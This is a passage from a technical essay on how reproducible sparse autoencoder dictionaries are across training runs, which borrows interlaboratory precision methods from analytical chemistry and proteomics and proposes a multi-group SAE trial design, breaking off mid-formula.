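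In synthetic tests with 48 known shapes, the number of active latents determined which type of representation appeared. SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution. In Llama, SAEs of five designs mostly showed dilution, and reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. When the shape represented calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

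Bhalla and colleagues argue that these equally valid alternatives can explain why dictionaries vary between runs. This is plausible, but they did not compare seeds. A direct test would be to train several SAEs on the same layer and check whether their latents for the days of the week divide up the loop differently. The test would have to compare groups of latents, and decoder similarity would be a poor way to find these groups. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, latents for the same concept often had dissimilar directions, and using statistics on which latents fire together worked much better for identifying the groups.

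Curved concepts can also make a shortage of latents worse. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found in a toy example that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by covering a circle with more and more latents. If this also happens in real SAEs, a common curved concept could take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

### Errors in the encoder

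Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder may assign the wrong activations. It scores each latent separately in a single pass, but the right activation for one latent depends on which others are active. Suppose two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6, each encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and the input is exactly the first latent's direction. The correct activations are 1 and 0, but the encoder's scores are 1 and 0.6. Adding an offset of −0.6 to both scores would remove the false activation but shrink the correct one to 0.4. Per-input optimisation avoids this trade-off by adjusting all the activations together until they reconstruct the input as well as possible.

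Choi and colleagues measured the cost of this shortcut on synthetic data with known features, about 60 of them active at a time. They trained ordinary SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and compared the encoder's activations with those found by per-input optimisation. The table shows how closely the learned directions matched the true ones and how strongly the activations correlated with the true activations:

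| Design | Latents | Match with true directions | Activations from encoder | Activations after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

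The dictionaries with 3,072 latents were almost perfect, and most of the error in the activations came from the encoder. Better activations could hardly help with 12,288 latents, because the dictionaries were wrong.

These results don't show whether encoder errors cause bad dictionaries, because the dictionaries were frozen. Choi and colleagues suspect that they do. During training, the decoder learns its directions from the encoder's activations, so errors in the activations also shift the directions, and different seeds could produce different errors. In support of this, their method, which uses per-input optimisation throughout training, recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. The method also makes two other changes, so its success can't be attributed to better activations alone. Its runs disagreed more on real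 models than on synthetic data. The researchers think this may be because real activations contain more concepts, more uneven frequencies and some structure that is not a sparse sum of directions.

A better encoder does not always increase agreement, however. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested an encoder that refines its activations in five steps:

| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity between runs |
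|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Single pass | 0.318 | 0.933 |
| Synthetic | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Pythia 160M | Single pass | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| Pythia 160M | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On Pythia, the SAEs with the better encoder reconstructed activations more accurately but agreed less with one another. The paper attributes the lower agreement to optimisation, which did not reliably reach the same good solution. The result also shows a limit of the uniqueness theorems, which guarantee agreement only as the error approaches zero. An SAE whose error is still far from zero can improve its reconstructions without becoming more reproducible.

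The same paper proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on some inputs.

### What more training could remove

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features an SAE learns from a random sample of the data converge to those it would learn from all the data as the sample grows. The proof assumes that training gets ever closer to the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. More data and longer training can help satisfy the first assumption but don't affect whether the second holds.

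Some disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early, and more training removes it. Longer training might also help a more complex encoder reach the same solution each time, but it can't remove the limits of a single-pass encoder.

More training can't change the size of a dictionary, so runs may still differ when it has too many or too few latents. In Song and colleagues' test with 160 latents for 80 features, the runs became more consistent in which latents they used for the true features, but never fully consistent. With too few latents, runs would converge only if one selection of features were clearly better than the rest.

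More training is least likely to help runs agree where many sets of directions are equally good, as may be true of curved concepts. The plateau in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs is consistent with such a limit, but each run could instead have become stuck in a different imperfect solution, which a better training method might avoid.

No study has measured how much each cause contributes to the disagreement in a real model, but the GPT-2 results put a rough limit on one cause, shared subspaces. An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that about 25% of features have no match in another run. Unstable features make up 10% of the dictionary and almost never have a match, so they account for about two-fifths of these failures. Nearly all of the rest come from features that reappear in only some runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not include in their subspace analysis. Even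 if shared subspaces explained every unstable feature, more than half of the disagreement would remain unexplained.

To separate the causes, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on one layer with several seeds, changing one choice at a time, such as the encoder or the number of latents. They could then compare subspaces as well as single directions. The effects might not be additive, because the causes can interact. For example, a better encoder might make duplicates of common features less likely, which would free latents for rare ones.

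## How analytical chemists measure repeatability and reproducibility

Analytical chemists test a method by sending the same material to several laboratories and comparing the results. If the method returns a number, standard formulas separate variation within each laboratory from variation between laboratories. Methods that give a yes-or-no result need other measures. Methods that return a list of substances are the closest parallel to SAEs, because two runs on one sample often produce lists that only partly overlap.

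### The collaborative trial

In a collaborative trial, an organiser prepares a homogeneous material and sends portions of it to a group of laboratories, which all follow the same written method. *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995) sets out IUPAC's minimum requirements. At least eight laboratories must report results for each material, or five if the equipment is too expensive or specialised for eight to take part. The trial normally needs at least five materials. Each combination of a substance, whatever contains it and a concentration counts as a separate material, so lead in drinking water at two concentrations counts as two.

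Each laboratory should analyse each material at least twice, ideally without knowing which portions are duplicates. An analyst who knows two portions are identical might repeat a measurement that looks wrong, or round the second result towards the first. Horwitz considers it even better for the organiser to send two samples whose concentrations differ by a few percent, so the analyst has no reason to expect identical results.

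Two statistical tests look for outliers. Cochran's test flags a laboratory whose replicates vary unusually widely, and Grubbs' test flags one whose average is unusually far from the others. The organiser removes flagged laboratories, but no more than two in every nine. The published report states how many laboratories the organiser removed and includes their valid data. Without such rules, an organiser could make almost any method look precise by discarding inconvenient results. Horwitz prefers to contact the laboratory first, because finding a mistake is a better reason to exclude a result than a statistical test.

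Collaborative trials take a lot of work, so the protocol reserves them for methods that have already done well within one laboratory. If a method's results vary too much from day to day in one laboratory, there is no reason to expect better agreement between laboratories.

In a laboratory performance study, each laboratory uses its own method on the same material. This tests how well the laboratories perform, whereas a collaborative trial tests one method. Comparing the SAEs that several groups have already trained for Gemma 2 2B would resemble a laboratory performance study, because each group chose its own training recipe.

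### Laboratory effects and repeat error

ISO models each result in a collaborative trial as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general average for the material, B is the laboratory's own deviation from that average, and e is the random error in a single measurement. B stays the same when a laboratory repeats the measurement over a short time, while e changes. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the variance between laboratories and the repeatability variance:

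s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Suppose five laboratories each measure the same material twice:

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average | Variance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 107 | 105 | 8 |
| B | 96 | 98 | 97 | 2 |
| C | 95 | 99 | 97 | 8 |
| D | 100 | 102 | 101 | 2 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The average variance within a laboratory is 4, so the repeatability standard deviation s_r is 2. The variance of the five laboratory averages is 11, but 4/2 = 2 of this is repeat error, because each average comes from only two results. The remaining 9 is due to the laboratory effect, so s_L is 3. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6.

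Chemists often turn these figures into limits on the difference between two results. Horwitz's *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of collaborative studies* (1988) explains that two results should differ by no more than the relevant limit 95% of the time. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, and 95% of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. The limit is therefore 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation. In the example, the repeatability limit is 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 × 3.6 = 10.1. No two results from the same laboratory in the table differ by more than 4, which is within the repeatability limit. Of the 40 possible pairs of results from different laboratories, two, or 5%, differ by more than the reproducibility limit.

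Repeating a measurement in one laboratory reduces only the repeat error. If a laboratory in the example averaged 100 results, the standard deviation of its average would be √(9 + 4/100), or about 3.0, compared with 3.6 for a single result. Similarly, a group that trains 100 SAEs with different seeds can learn precisely what its own recipe tends to produce, but not how much another group's dictionaries would differ. The formula does not apply directly to dictionaries, because a dictionary is a list of directions rather than a single number, but disagreement within a group can still be distinguished from disagreement between groups.

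ISO defines a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and site. One site can therefore count as several laboratories if it has several operators with independent equipment. The standard's third edition, published in December 2025, mainly corrects typing errors, subscripts and references.

These figures describe only precision. To detect an error in the general average m, such as one caused by a written method that always loses a tenth of the substance, the organiser needs a material whose true content is known independently.

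### How much disagreement is normal

A reproducibility standard deviation means little without some idea of what other methods achieve. For chemical analysis, the Horwitz equation predicts it from the concentration alone:

PRSD_R = 2C^(−0.15)

C is the concentration as a fraction of the total mass, and the result is the expected standard deviation between laboratories as a percentage of the average. At one part per million, C is 10⁻⁶ and the prediction is 2 × 10^0.9, or about 16%. Each hundredfold dilution roughly doubles this percentage.

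AOAC International's *Standard Method Performance Requirements* (2016) lists these predictions beside the spread it expects within one laboratory. (AOAC International is an association that publishes official methods of analysis.)

| Concentration | Expected spread within a laboratory | Expected spread between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 100 parts per million | 5.3% | 8% |
| 1 part per million | 11% | 16% |
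| 1 part per billion | 30% | 45% |

The repeatability standard deviation is about two-thirds of the reproducibility standard deviation at every concentration. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so repeat error accounts for about four-ninths of the total variance and differences between laboratories account for the other five-ninths. A chemist who judged a method only by replicates from one laboratory would miss that larger share.

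The HorRat is the observed spread between laboratories divided by the Horwitz prediction. If laboratories measuring a substance at one part per million have a relative standard deviation of 24%, the HorRat is 24/16, or 1.5. Chemists commonly accept values between 0.5 and 2. A draft guideline from CIPAC (2018), an international council for pesticide analysis, uses a more detailed scale:

| HorRat | Verdict |
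|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Acceptable with a reasonable explanation |
| 0.3 to 1 | Fully acceptable |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Acceptable with a reasonable explanation |
| Above 2 | Not acceptable |

The lower boundary exists because unusually good agreement can mean that something went wrong with the trial. For example, laboratories might have consulted each other or reported averages as single results. The Gemma Scope SAEs are comparable because they all started from the same seed.

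SAE researchers have no equivalent of the Horwitz equation. How often a latent fires, the obvious counterpart of concentration, is a poor predictor of agreement between runs. A researcher who finds 50% agreement therefore cannot look up whether that is good or bad for a feature that fires that often.

### Ruggedness tests

Even a careful written method leaves room for small differences in how laboratories carry it out. If the method specifies "about 60°C", one laboratory may heat a sample to 58°C and another to 62°C. In a ruggedness test, a single laboratory deliberately changes such settings to find out which ones affect the results. Horwitz explains that these tests show how tightly analysts must control each setting, and that the written method should include the permitted ranges.

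A chemist could test one setting at a time, but it is usually more efficient to change several together in a balanced pattern. Here is a design for three settings in four runs:

| Run | Temperature | Extraction time | Acidity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Long | High | 100 |
| 2 | High | Short | Low | 101 |
| 3 | Low | Long | Low | 95 |
| 4 | Low | Short | High | 94 |

The average is 100.5 at the high temperature and 94.5 at the low one, so temperature changes the result by 6. Each temperature appears once with each extraction time and once with each acidity, so the effects of those settings cancel out. The same calculation gives an effect of 0 for extraction time and −1 for acidity. The instructions should specify the temperature closely but can allow more variation in the other two settings. A similar design with eight runs can test seven settings.

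The design can use so few runs only by assuming that settings do not interact. If a long extraction changed the result only at a high temperature, the design above could not separate that effect from the effect of acidity. Interactions are quite possible for SAEs, where the effect of changing the dictionary size may depend on the sparsity level. A small design could still give a useful first ranking of the settings, but a follow-up would need to test the most important ones in every combination.

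### Methods that answer present or absent

Some methods report only whether a sample contains something, such as *Salmonella* in food. AOAC International also treats a method as yes-or-no if it measures a number but reports only whether that number passes a cut-off. Its example is PCR, which copies DNA until there is enough to detect. The instrument records how many rounds of copying this took, and the laboratory converts the number into "present" or "absent". Researchers do the same in feature matching when they use a cut-off of 0.7 to convert a cosine similarity into "shared" or "missing".

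Yes-or-no results contain less information than numbers, so a trial needs more of them. For a quantitative method, AOAC International asks for at least eight valid sets of results with two replicates at each of five concentrations, or at least 80 results in total. For a yes-or-no method, it asks for at least ten sets with six replicates at each of the five concentrations, or at least 300 results.

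Standard deviations are of little use for such results. Langton, Chevennement and colleagues (2002), in *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods*, introduced two replacements:

- **Accordance** is the chance that two identical samples get the same result in the same laboratory.
- **Concordance** is the chance that two identical samples get the same result in different laboratories.

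The International Seed Testing Association's *Langton-accordance and Concordance Tool* treats them as the equivalents of repeatability and reproducibility. Suppose four laboratories each test five identical portions:

| Laboratory | Positive results | Pairs of results that agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

Accordance is the average of the last column, or 80%. To calculate concordance, we pair every result with every result from the other laboratories. Of these 150 pairs, 83 agree, so concordance is 55%. The 25-percentage-point gap comes from differences between the laboratories, mainly because laboratory D rarely detects what the others usually detect.

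Both measures count two negative results as agreement, which can be misleading. If a method gives a positive result with probability p in every laboratory, accordance and concordance both equal

p² + (1 − p)²

Accordance, the probability that two runs give the same result, is about 90% when the detection probability p is 0.95, but also when p is 0.05. A method that almost never detects a contaminant can therefore have high accordance. For an SAE feature with a reappearance probability of 0.80, two new runs would give the same result 68% of the time. A feature that almost never reappeared would score higher, so accordance is useful only alongside the detection rate.

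That rate is the probability of detection (POD), the chance that the method gives a positive result at a given concentration. Chemists plot POD against concentration, and the curve usually rises. AOAC International prefers this curve over separate figures for false positives and false negatives because it contains both. The value at zero concentration, POD(0), is the false positive rate. At any higher concentration c, the false negative rate is 1 − POD(c). A method might detect a contaminant 99% of the time at a high concentration and 40% of the time at a low one, and a single "sensitivity" figure would hide that difference.

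A laboratory measures POD(0) by testing blanks, which are samples without the substance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which is close to a blank because it has learned nothing from text. The rest of the curve is harder to measure for SAEs, because nobody can prepare a series of real language models that contain known amounts of a feature.

Showing that a detection probability is high takes many trials. According to AOAC International's table, three positives out of three are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 50%. Concluding that it is at least 80% takes 11 out of 11, and at least 95% takes either 60 out of 60 or 95 out of 96.

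The same calculation applies to SAE features if each new seed counts as an independent trial. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it matched in two out of two runs, which on its own would support only a reappearance probability of at least about 40%. Gerasimov and colleagues required 91 matches out of 95, which would support a probability of at least about 91%, slightly below their nominal 95%.

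### Methods that return a list

An analyst testing for lead knows in advance what to measure, but in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, the question is often which proteins a sample contains. *Approaches for assessing performance of high-resolution mass spectrometry–based non-targeted analysis methods* (2022) points out that methods for known chemicals have well-defined, widely accepted performance criteria but are poorly suited to finding unknown ones. SAE research also starts without a list of features to look for.

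In a typical proteomics experiment, an enzyme cuts the proteins into shorter chains called peptides, which pass through a column that separates them over time. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of the peptides as they emerge, selects some, and breaks those into fragments. Software compares the fragments with a database to identify each peptide, and infers from the peptides which proteins were present.

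The selection step makes the list vary between runs. In data-dependent acquisition, the older approach, the instrument selects which peptides to fragment during the run. If more peptides arrive at once than it has time to select, the selection becomes partly random, as *A uniform data processing pipeline enables harmonized nanoparticle protein corona analysis* (2024) explains.

In *Repeatability and reproducibility in proteomic identifications by liquid chromatography-tandem mass spectrometry* (2010), Tabb, Vega-Montoto and colleagues compared the peptides identified in 144 experiments on eight instruments. The samples ranged from simple protein mixtures to the contents of yeast cells. The peptide lists from two runs of the same sample on the same instrument overlapped by only 35% to 60%.

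The percentage overlap between two peptide lists, like an agreement rate, depends on the denominator. If two lists of 1,000 peptides share 600, the overlap is 60% of each list but 43% of the 1,400 different peptides in the combined list. For two equally long lists, an overlap of 35% to 60% of the combined list would be 52% to 75% of each list. On either definition, repeated peptide lists agree about as well as the TopK dictionaries in most of the seed studies.

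Tabb and colleagues found that peptide repeatability did not seem to change with sample complexity, even when the number of identified spectra changed tenfold. This suggests that complexity did not cause the low overlap. Even the simplest samples contained more peptides than one run could identify. Peptides with strong signals were among the most repeatable. Similarly, latents that fire frequently tend to reappear more reliably than rare ones.

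Agreement between different instruments of the same type was only several percentage points lower than agreement between runs on one instrument, so most of the disagreement was already present in repeated runs. In AOAC International's expected values for concentrations, by contrast, differences between laboratories account for more than half of the variance. Nobody has compared SAE dictionaries from different groups, so we don't know whether SAEs follow either pattern.

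Lists of proteins were more repeatable than lists of peptides, partly because a protein produces many peptides and different runs can identify it from different ones. If a protein has five peptides and each has a 50% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 97%. SAE latents may similarly be more reproducible as groups than individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run even though the individual directions change. However, larger groups have more chances to match by accident, so a higher agreement rate for groups is not necessarily an improvement.

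### Errors in turning data into lists

Some of the disagreement between lists arises after the measurement. Wehr, in the trade journal *LCGC North America*, describes a test by the Human Proteome Organization, which sent a mixture of 20 purified human proteins to 27 laboratories. The laboratories used their own instruments and procedures but the same version of a protein database. Only seven correctly reported all 20 proteins. The other 20 fell into three groups:

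| Laboratories | Problems |
|---|---|
| 7 | Errors in naming the proteins |
| 6 | Naming errors, false positives and the same protein listed more than once |
| 7 | Various problems, including poor digestion by the enzyme, too few peptides sampled, search errors and overly strict criteria |

The organisers had also made sure that each protein contained at least one peptide of nearly the same mass, to test whether the instruments would miss some. Only one laboratory reported all 22 of these peptides. Six of them contained the amino acid cysteine, which sample preparation changes chemically, and only three other laboratories reported any of those six.

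The organisers then collected the raw data and analysed all of it the same way. *A uniform data processing pipeline enables harmonized nanoparticle protein corona analysis* reports that they found all 20 proteins in the data from all 27 laboratories. *Reproducible proteomics* attributes most of the problems to the database searches that turn spectra into protein names. The database also listed the same protein under several identifiers, so two laboratories could appear to disagree when they had found the same protein.

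SAE researchers face a similar naming problem when they compare features by their written descriptions. Two language models might describe the same latent as "legal references" and "abbreviations in court citations". Groups that want to compare dictionaries should therefore exchange weights, so that one team can apply the same matching rule to all of them. This removes disagreement that arises in the matching, but not disagreement that arises because one SAE never learned a feature.

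The initial reports from a larger test in 2006 were similar. *P2P proteomics* reports that 78 laboratories analysed a mixture of 48 known proteins, and only 35% of the laboratories correctly identified more than 40. Most laboratories also reported extra proteins. Some of these may have been real impurities, so the organisers could not count them all as errors.

### Newer proteomics trials

More recent trials show that agreement can improve when laboratories change their procedures. *Multicenter Collaborative Study to Optimize Mass Spectrometry Workflows of Clinical Specimens* (2023) compared six laboratories before and after they shared their settings. For spinal fluid, the number of proteins that every setup detected rose from 102 to 232, or from 8% to 21% of all the proteins found. For blood plasma, it rose only from 111 to 117, about 25% of the total both times.

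These percentages look very low partly because they count only proteins that appeared in every replicate of every setup. Adding a setup can only shorten the list of proteins common to all setups and lengthen the combined list. If six setups each independently detected every protein with a probability of 0.8, any two lists would share about 80% of their entries, but only 26% of the proteins would appear in all six. The same effect would occur in a study that compares many SAEs, so its overlap across all runs is not directly comparable to another study's overlap between two runs.

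Changing how the instrument selects peptides can help too. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument fragments everything within a series of mass ranges instead of selecting individual peptides. *Multicenter evaluation of label-free quantification in human plasma* (2025) compared the two approaches at 12 sites, using 1,116 runs analyzed centrally. Data-independent acquisition identified more proteins, left fewer gaps in the data and measured amounts more precisely. The protein lists from different setups overlapped heavily, even though a few abundant proteins in plasma can hide thousands of scarce ones.

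The improvement is encouraging for SAEs because the older protein lists looked similarly inconsistent to lists of SAE features. But proteomics had an advantage because the proteins were in the sample whether or not the instrument selected them. If a language model represents some concepts without any natural set of directions, removing randomness from SAE training might make the feature lists agree without making them more correct.

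Time is another source of variation. *Multicenter Longitudinal Quality Assessment of MS-Based Proteomics in Plasma and Serum* (2025) describes a study in which eight German centres measured the same kinds of sample at three points over 9 to 12 months. The study standardised only the amount that went into the instrument and analysed all the raw data centrally. This design can separate changes within one centre from differences between centres. One aim was to find a core set of proteins that every platform at every site detected consistently.

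### Screening for unknown chemicals

Environmental chemists use similar instruments to look for unexpected pollutants, a practice called non-targeted screening. Their lists are harder to check than those in proteomics because there is no complete database of the chemicals that might be in a river. Different chemicals can also have exactly the same mass.

The NORMAN network, a group of laboratories that study emerging pollutants, ran a trial on river water in 2013. Laboratories that detected a substance of the same mass disagreed about what it was. According to *“MS-Ready” structures for non-targeted high-resolution mass spectrometry screening studies*, most participants tentatively identified it as terbutylazine, a weedkiller. Three reports named propazine, which has the same mass but is not approved in Europe and should not normally be there. Some participants had apparently treated propazine's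 appearance in many published references as evidence.

Similarly, two groups could find SAE latents with nearly the same direction but interpret them as different features, especially if each group relied on a few examples of text. A high cosine similarity between the latents would not show which interpretation was right.

A later NORMAN trial examined differences in procedure. *Inter-laboratory mass spectrometry dataset based on passive sampling of drinking water* (2021) describes how 21 participants in 11 countries analysed samples of drinking water from before and after treatment, once with a common method and once with their own. If their lists agreed much better with the common method, differences in procedure would explain much of the disagreement. If the lists agreed equally poorly with both methods, the cause would more likely be the instruments, the interpretation of the data or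 random variation. For SAEs, having each group use both a common recipe and its own would be better than having it use only one, because agreement under the two conditions could be compared on the same material.

### Working with incomplete lists

Proteomics and non-targeted screening have remained useful even though their lists of detected compounds are incomplete. Researchers in both fields run replicates to see how reliably each compound appears. If a peptide is missing from one run, that is only weak evidence that the sample doesn't contain it. Peptides that appear in every run are a safer basis for further work.

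Replicates cannot reveal an error that every run repeats, so proteomics researchers also estimate how many of their identifications are false. They commonly add decoys, such as real protein sequences written backwards, to the database they search. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. Suppose the database contains equal numbers of real sequences and decoys. If a search accepts 2,000 matches to real sequences and 20 to decoys, about 20 of the 2,000 are probably wrong, a false discovery rate of about 1%.

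For SAEs, random dictionaries can serve as the decoys. They show how many matches to expect by chance, but provide no information about the features that one of the runs missed.

Chemists doing non-targeted analysis commonly grade each identification on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, they know only the exact mass. At the middle levels, they have a formula or one or more candidate structures, and at the highest, they have confirmed the structure by measuring a pure sample on the same instrument. Many participants in the river-water trial already tested for terbutylazine routinely, so they could compare the unknown substance with a reference sample. A laboratory that had only the mass and a long list of published references could still report propazine as a tentative candidate.

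## A repeatability and interlaboratory study for feature dictionaries

There appears to be no published trial in which several groups trained SAEs on the same layer by the same method and then compared the results, so the design below is a proposal. It follows collaborative trials in chemistry, except that the result for each dictionary is a yes or no for every feature on a shared list, rather than a concentration.

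### The material

Each material would be one layer of a language model and a fixed set of text. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a good candidate because at least four groups have already trained SAEs on it. Pythia 160M would need less compute. Horwitz's protocol normally specifies five materials, so the study could use three layers of one model and two of the other.

Chemists have to check that every portion they send out is the same. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* (Chabirand, Loiseau and colleagues, 2017) reports such a check for a trial of tests for a grapevine disease. This is easier for SAEs, since anyone can copy a model's weights and a text file exactly. The activations are bulkier, at about 2.3 terabytes for 500 million from Gemma at two bytes per number, so each group would probably compute its own and check a small sample against the organiser's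 values. The instructions should also specify the number format, since Song and colleagues ran Pythia with 32-bit numbers and Gemma with 16-bit ones.

### The written method

Each group should write its own training code from a shared description of the method, covering the SAE design, dictionary size, sparsity, optimiser and treatment of dead latents. If every group ran the same code on the same data, their dictionaries would differ little more than dictionaries trained from different seeds, and the trial would only be a large repeatability study.

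The document must also specify the number of training tokens. A group that stops training when the reconstruction error levels off could end up, as Liu did, with dictionaries that agree no better than random ones.

Each run in a trial should also have its own data order. If a group used one order for all its runs, any effect of that order would look like a difference between groups. Braun and colleagues used the seed to set both the starting weights and the text samples, so their comparison covers slightly more than repeatability in the strict sense.

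Each group could then train a second set of dictionaries with its usual recipe, just as the laboratories in the drinking-water trial used their own methods.

### Groups and runs

Three groups are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to estimate how much groups vary. Chemists require at least eight laboratories, or five for expensive methods. In food microbiology, trials of present-or-absent tests use ten or more laboratories, each with sets of six replicates (Hitchins, 2011, *The determinacy of reproducibility assessments of qualitative microbial food borne pathogen methods*).

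A practice round would help separate faulty code from real disagreement. Chabirand and colleagues first tested 14 laboratories on samples with known answers, and all five that went on to the repeat measurements had proved competent. Several laboratories could not get one of the seven methods to work. SAE groups could practise on synthetic activations with known features, and the organiser should publish how many groups failed.

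Each group would train six dictionaries per material. The organiser would use one to build the shared list and score the other five against it. If the organiser built the list from the scored dictionaries, every feature on it would be detected at least once, even a feature that a single training run produced by chance.

### The shared list

Gerasimov and colleagues have already built a list of this kind, though they used it to initialise new SAEs. They went through the latents of several dictionaries in turn and added each decoder direction to the list unless it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction already there.

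The list depends on the order of the latents. Suppose direction B has a similarity of 0.75 with both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.125. The list contains only B if B comes first, but both A and C if A comes first. The organiser should build the list several times in different random orders and check whether the conclusions change.

The list would be long, because the 35% of latents without a counterpart in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs would alone add about 100,000 features found only once. That is about three times as many features as one dictionary contains.

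For every scored dictionary, the organiser would count a listed feature as present if at least one latent has a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with it. A second test could compare the features' effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output alongside how many have a high decoder similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

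If the trial also compares written descriptions, one team should produce and score all of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) found that automatic interpretability scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the scoring, as well as on the features.

### One feature worked through

Suppose groups A, B and C each submit five dictionaries for scoring, and the organiser looks for one listed feature in all 15:

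| Group | Dictionaries with the feature | Pairs that agree within the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Accordance, the chance that two dictionaries from the same group give the same result, is the average of the last column:

(1.0 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.87

Concordance is the same chance for two dictionaries from different groups. Each pair of groups gives 5 × 5 = 25 comparisons:

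- A and B agree in 20, because all five of A's dictionaries and four of B's have the feature.
- A and C never agree.
- B and C agree in 5, because B's one dictionary without the feature agrees with all of C's.

Concordance is therefore 25/75, or 0.33. Each group looks consistent on its own, so group A would report a very reliable feature and group C would have no reason to suspect it was missing one.

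(Some studies calculate accordance by adding the squares of the proportions of positive and negative results, which pairs each result with itself as well as with the others. *Laboratory evaluation of the miniature direct-on-blood PCR nucleic acid lateral flow immunoassay*, a study of a malaria test, does this. The formula would give 0.89 here.)

The same results fit the variance formulas that chemists use for concentrations. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) describes a method that codes "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0 and applies those formulas directly. The repeatability variance is then 0.067 and the variance between groups is 0.267, which add up to a reproducibility variance of 0.333. Differences between groups account for 80% of the total. The two approaches are equivalent when every group has the same number of runs:

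accordance = 1 − 2s_r²

concordance = 1 − 2s_R²

High accordance can occur with either high or low concordance. ISO reports a trial in which ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* five times. Eight detected it every time, and the other two detected it three times each. Accordance is 0.88, almost the same as for the SAE feature, but concordance is 0.85. In Chabirand and colleagues' trial, one method had an accordance of 1.00 and a concordance of 0.40 on one sample. There were five laboratories, so three must always have got one result and two the other.

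### Reading thousands of features at once

A split like 5, 4 and 0 would rarely occur by chance for a single feature chosen in advance. Nine detections can be distributed among 15 dictionaries in 5,005 ways, and only 30 of these (0.6%) give this split in any order. But a trial would test many features. If 20,000 features had nine detections each, about 120 would split this way even if the groups did not differ. The organiser should compare the number of split features with the number expected by chance before naming any of them.

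Averages over the whole list can also mislead:

| Detections by A, B and C | Overall detection rate | Accordance | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 60% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 7% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Both measures count shared absence as agreement, so the feature in the last row scores well even though only one dictionary contains it. The shared list would contain many such features, and their scores could make the average accordance and concordance high even if the groups agreed on little of interest. It would be better to average separately over features with similar detection rates.

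### Shared seeds and selected runs

Repeat runs in a trial are useful only if they are independent. Gemma Scope can't supply them because, as Paulo and Belrose learned, all its SAEs started from the same seed. In two of these SAEs of the same size, latents with the same index start with the same direction. One Gemma Scope dictionary could still serve as a single result from one group.

Different groups could also use the same seed by accident. Song and colleagues used seeds 42, 43 and 44, and 42 is a popular default. Two groups that used the same software library and the same seed might start from identical weights, which would probably raise concordance. The organiser should assign the seeds and check the results for shared initialisation. If two dictionaries are independent, one-to-one matching should pair only about one latent with the latent in the same position in the other dictionary,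 whatever the size of the dictionaries. Hundreds of such pairs would indicate that the dictionaries started from the same weights.

Groups may also tune their settings for agreement, as Song and colleagues did to find out how much agreement is achievable. In a trial, this would make the method look more precise than it is in ordinary use. A group could also train 20 dictionaries and submit only the five most similar. To prevent both, the organiser should fix all the settings in advance, require every assigned run, including failures, and keep the groups from seeing each other's dictionaries. Unlike in a chemistry trial, the organiser can also check a submission by rerunning the group's code with the assigned seed, which should reproduce the dictionary almost exactly.

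### Why 36 pairs are not 36 observations

Paulo and Belrose's nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run belongs to eight of them. If one run produces an unusual dictionary, the scores for all eight of its pairs fall.

A simple model shows how far off the error bars would be if they ignored this dependence. Write the score for runs i and j as

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where μ is the general average, a_i is the tendency of run i to agree with other runs, and e_ij is specific to the pair. With n runs, the variance of the average score is

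4σ_a²/n + 2σ_e²/(n(n − 1))

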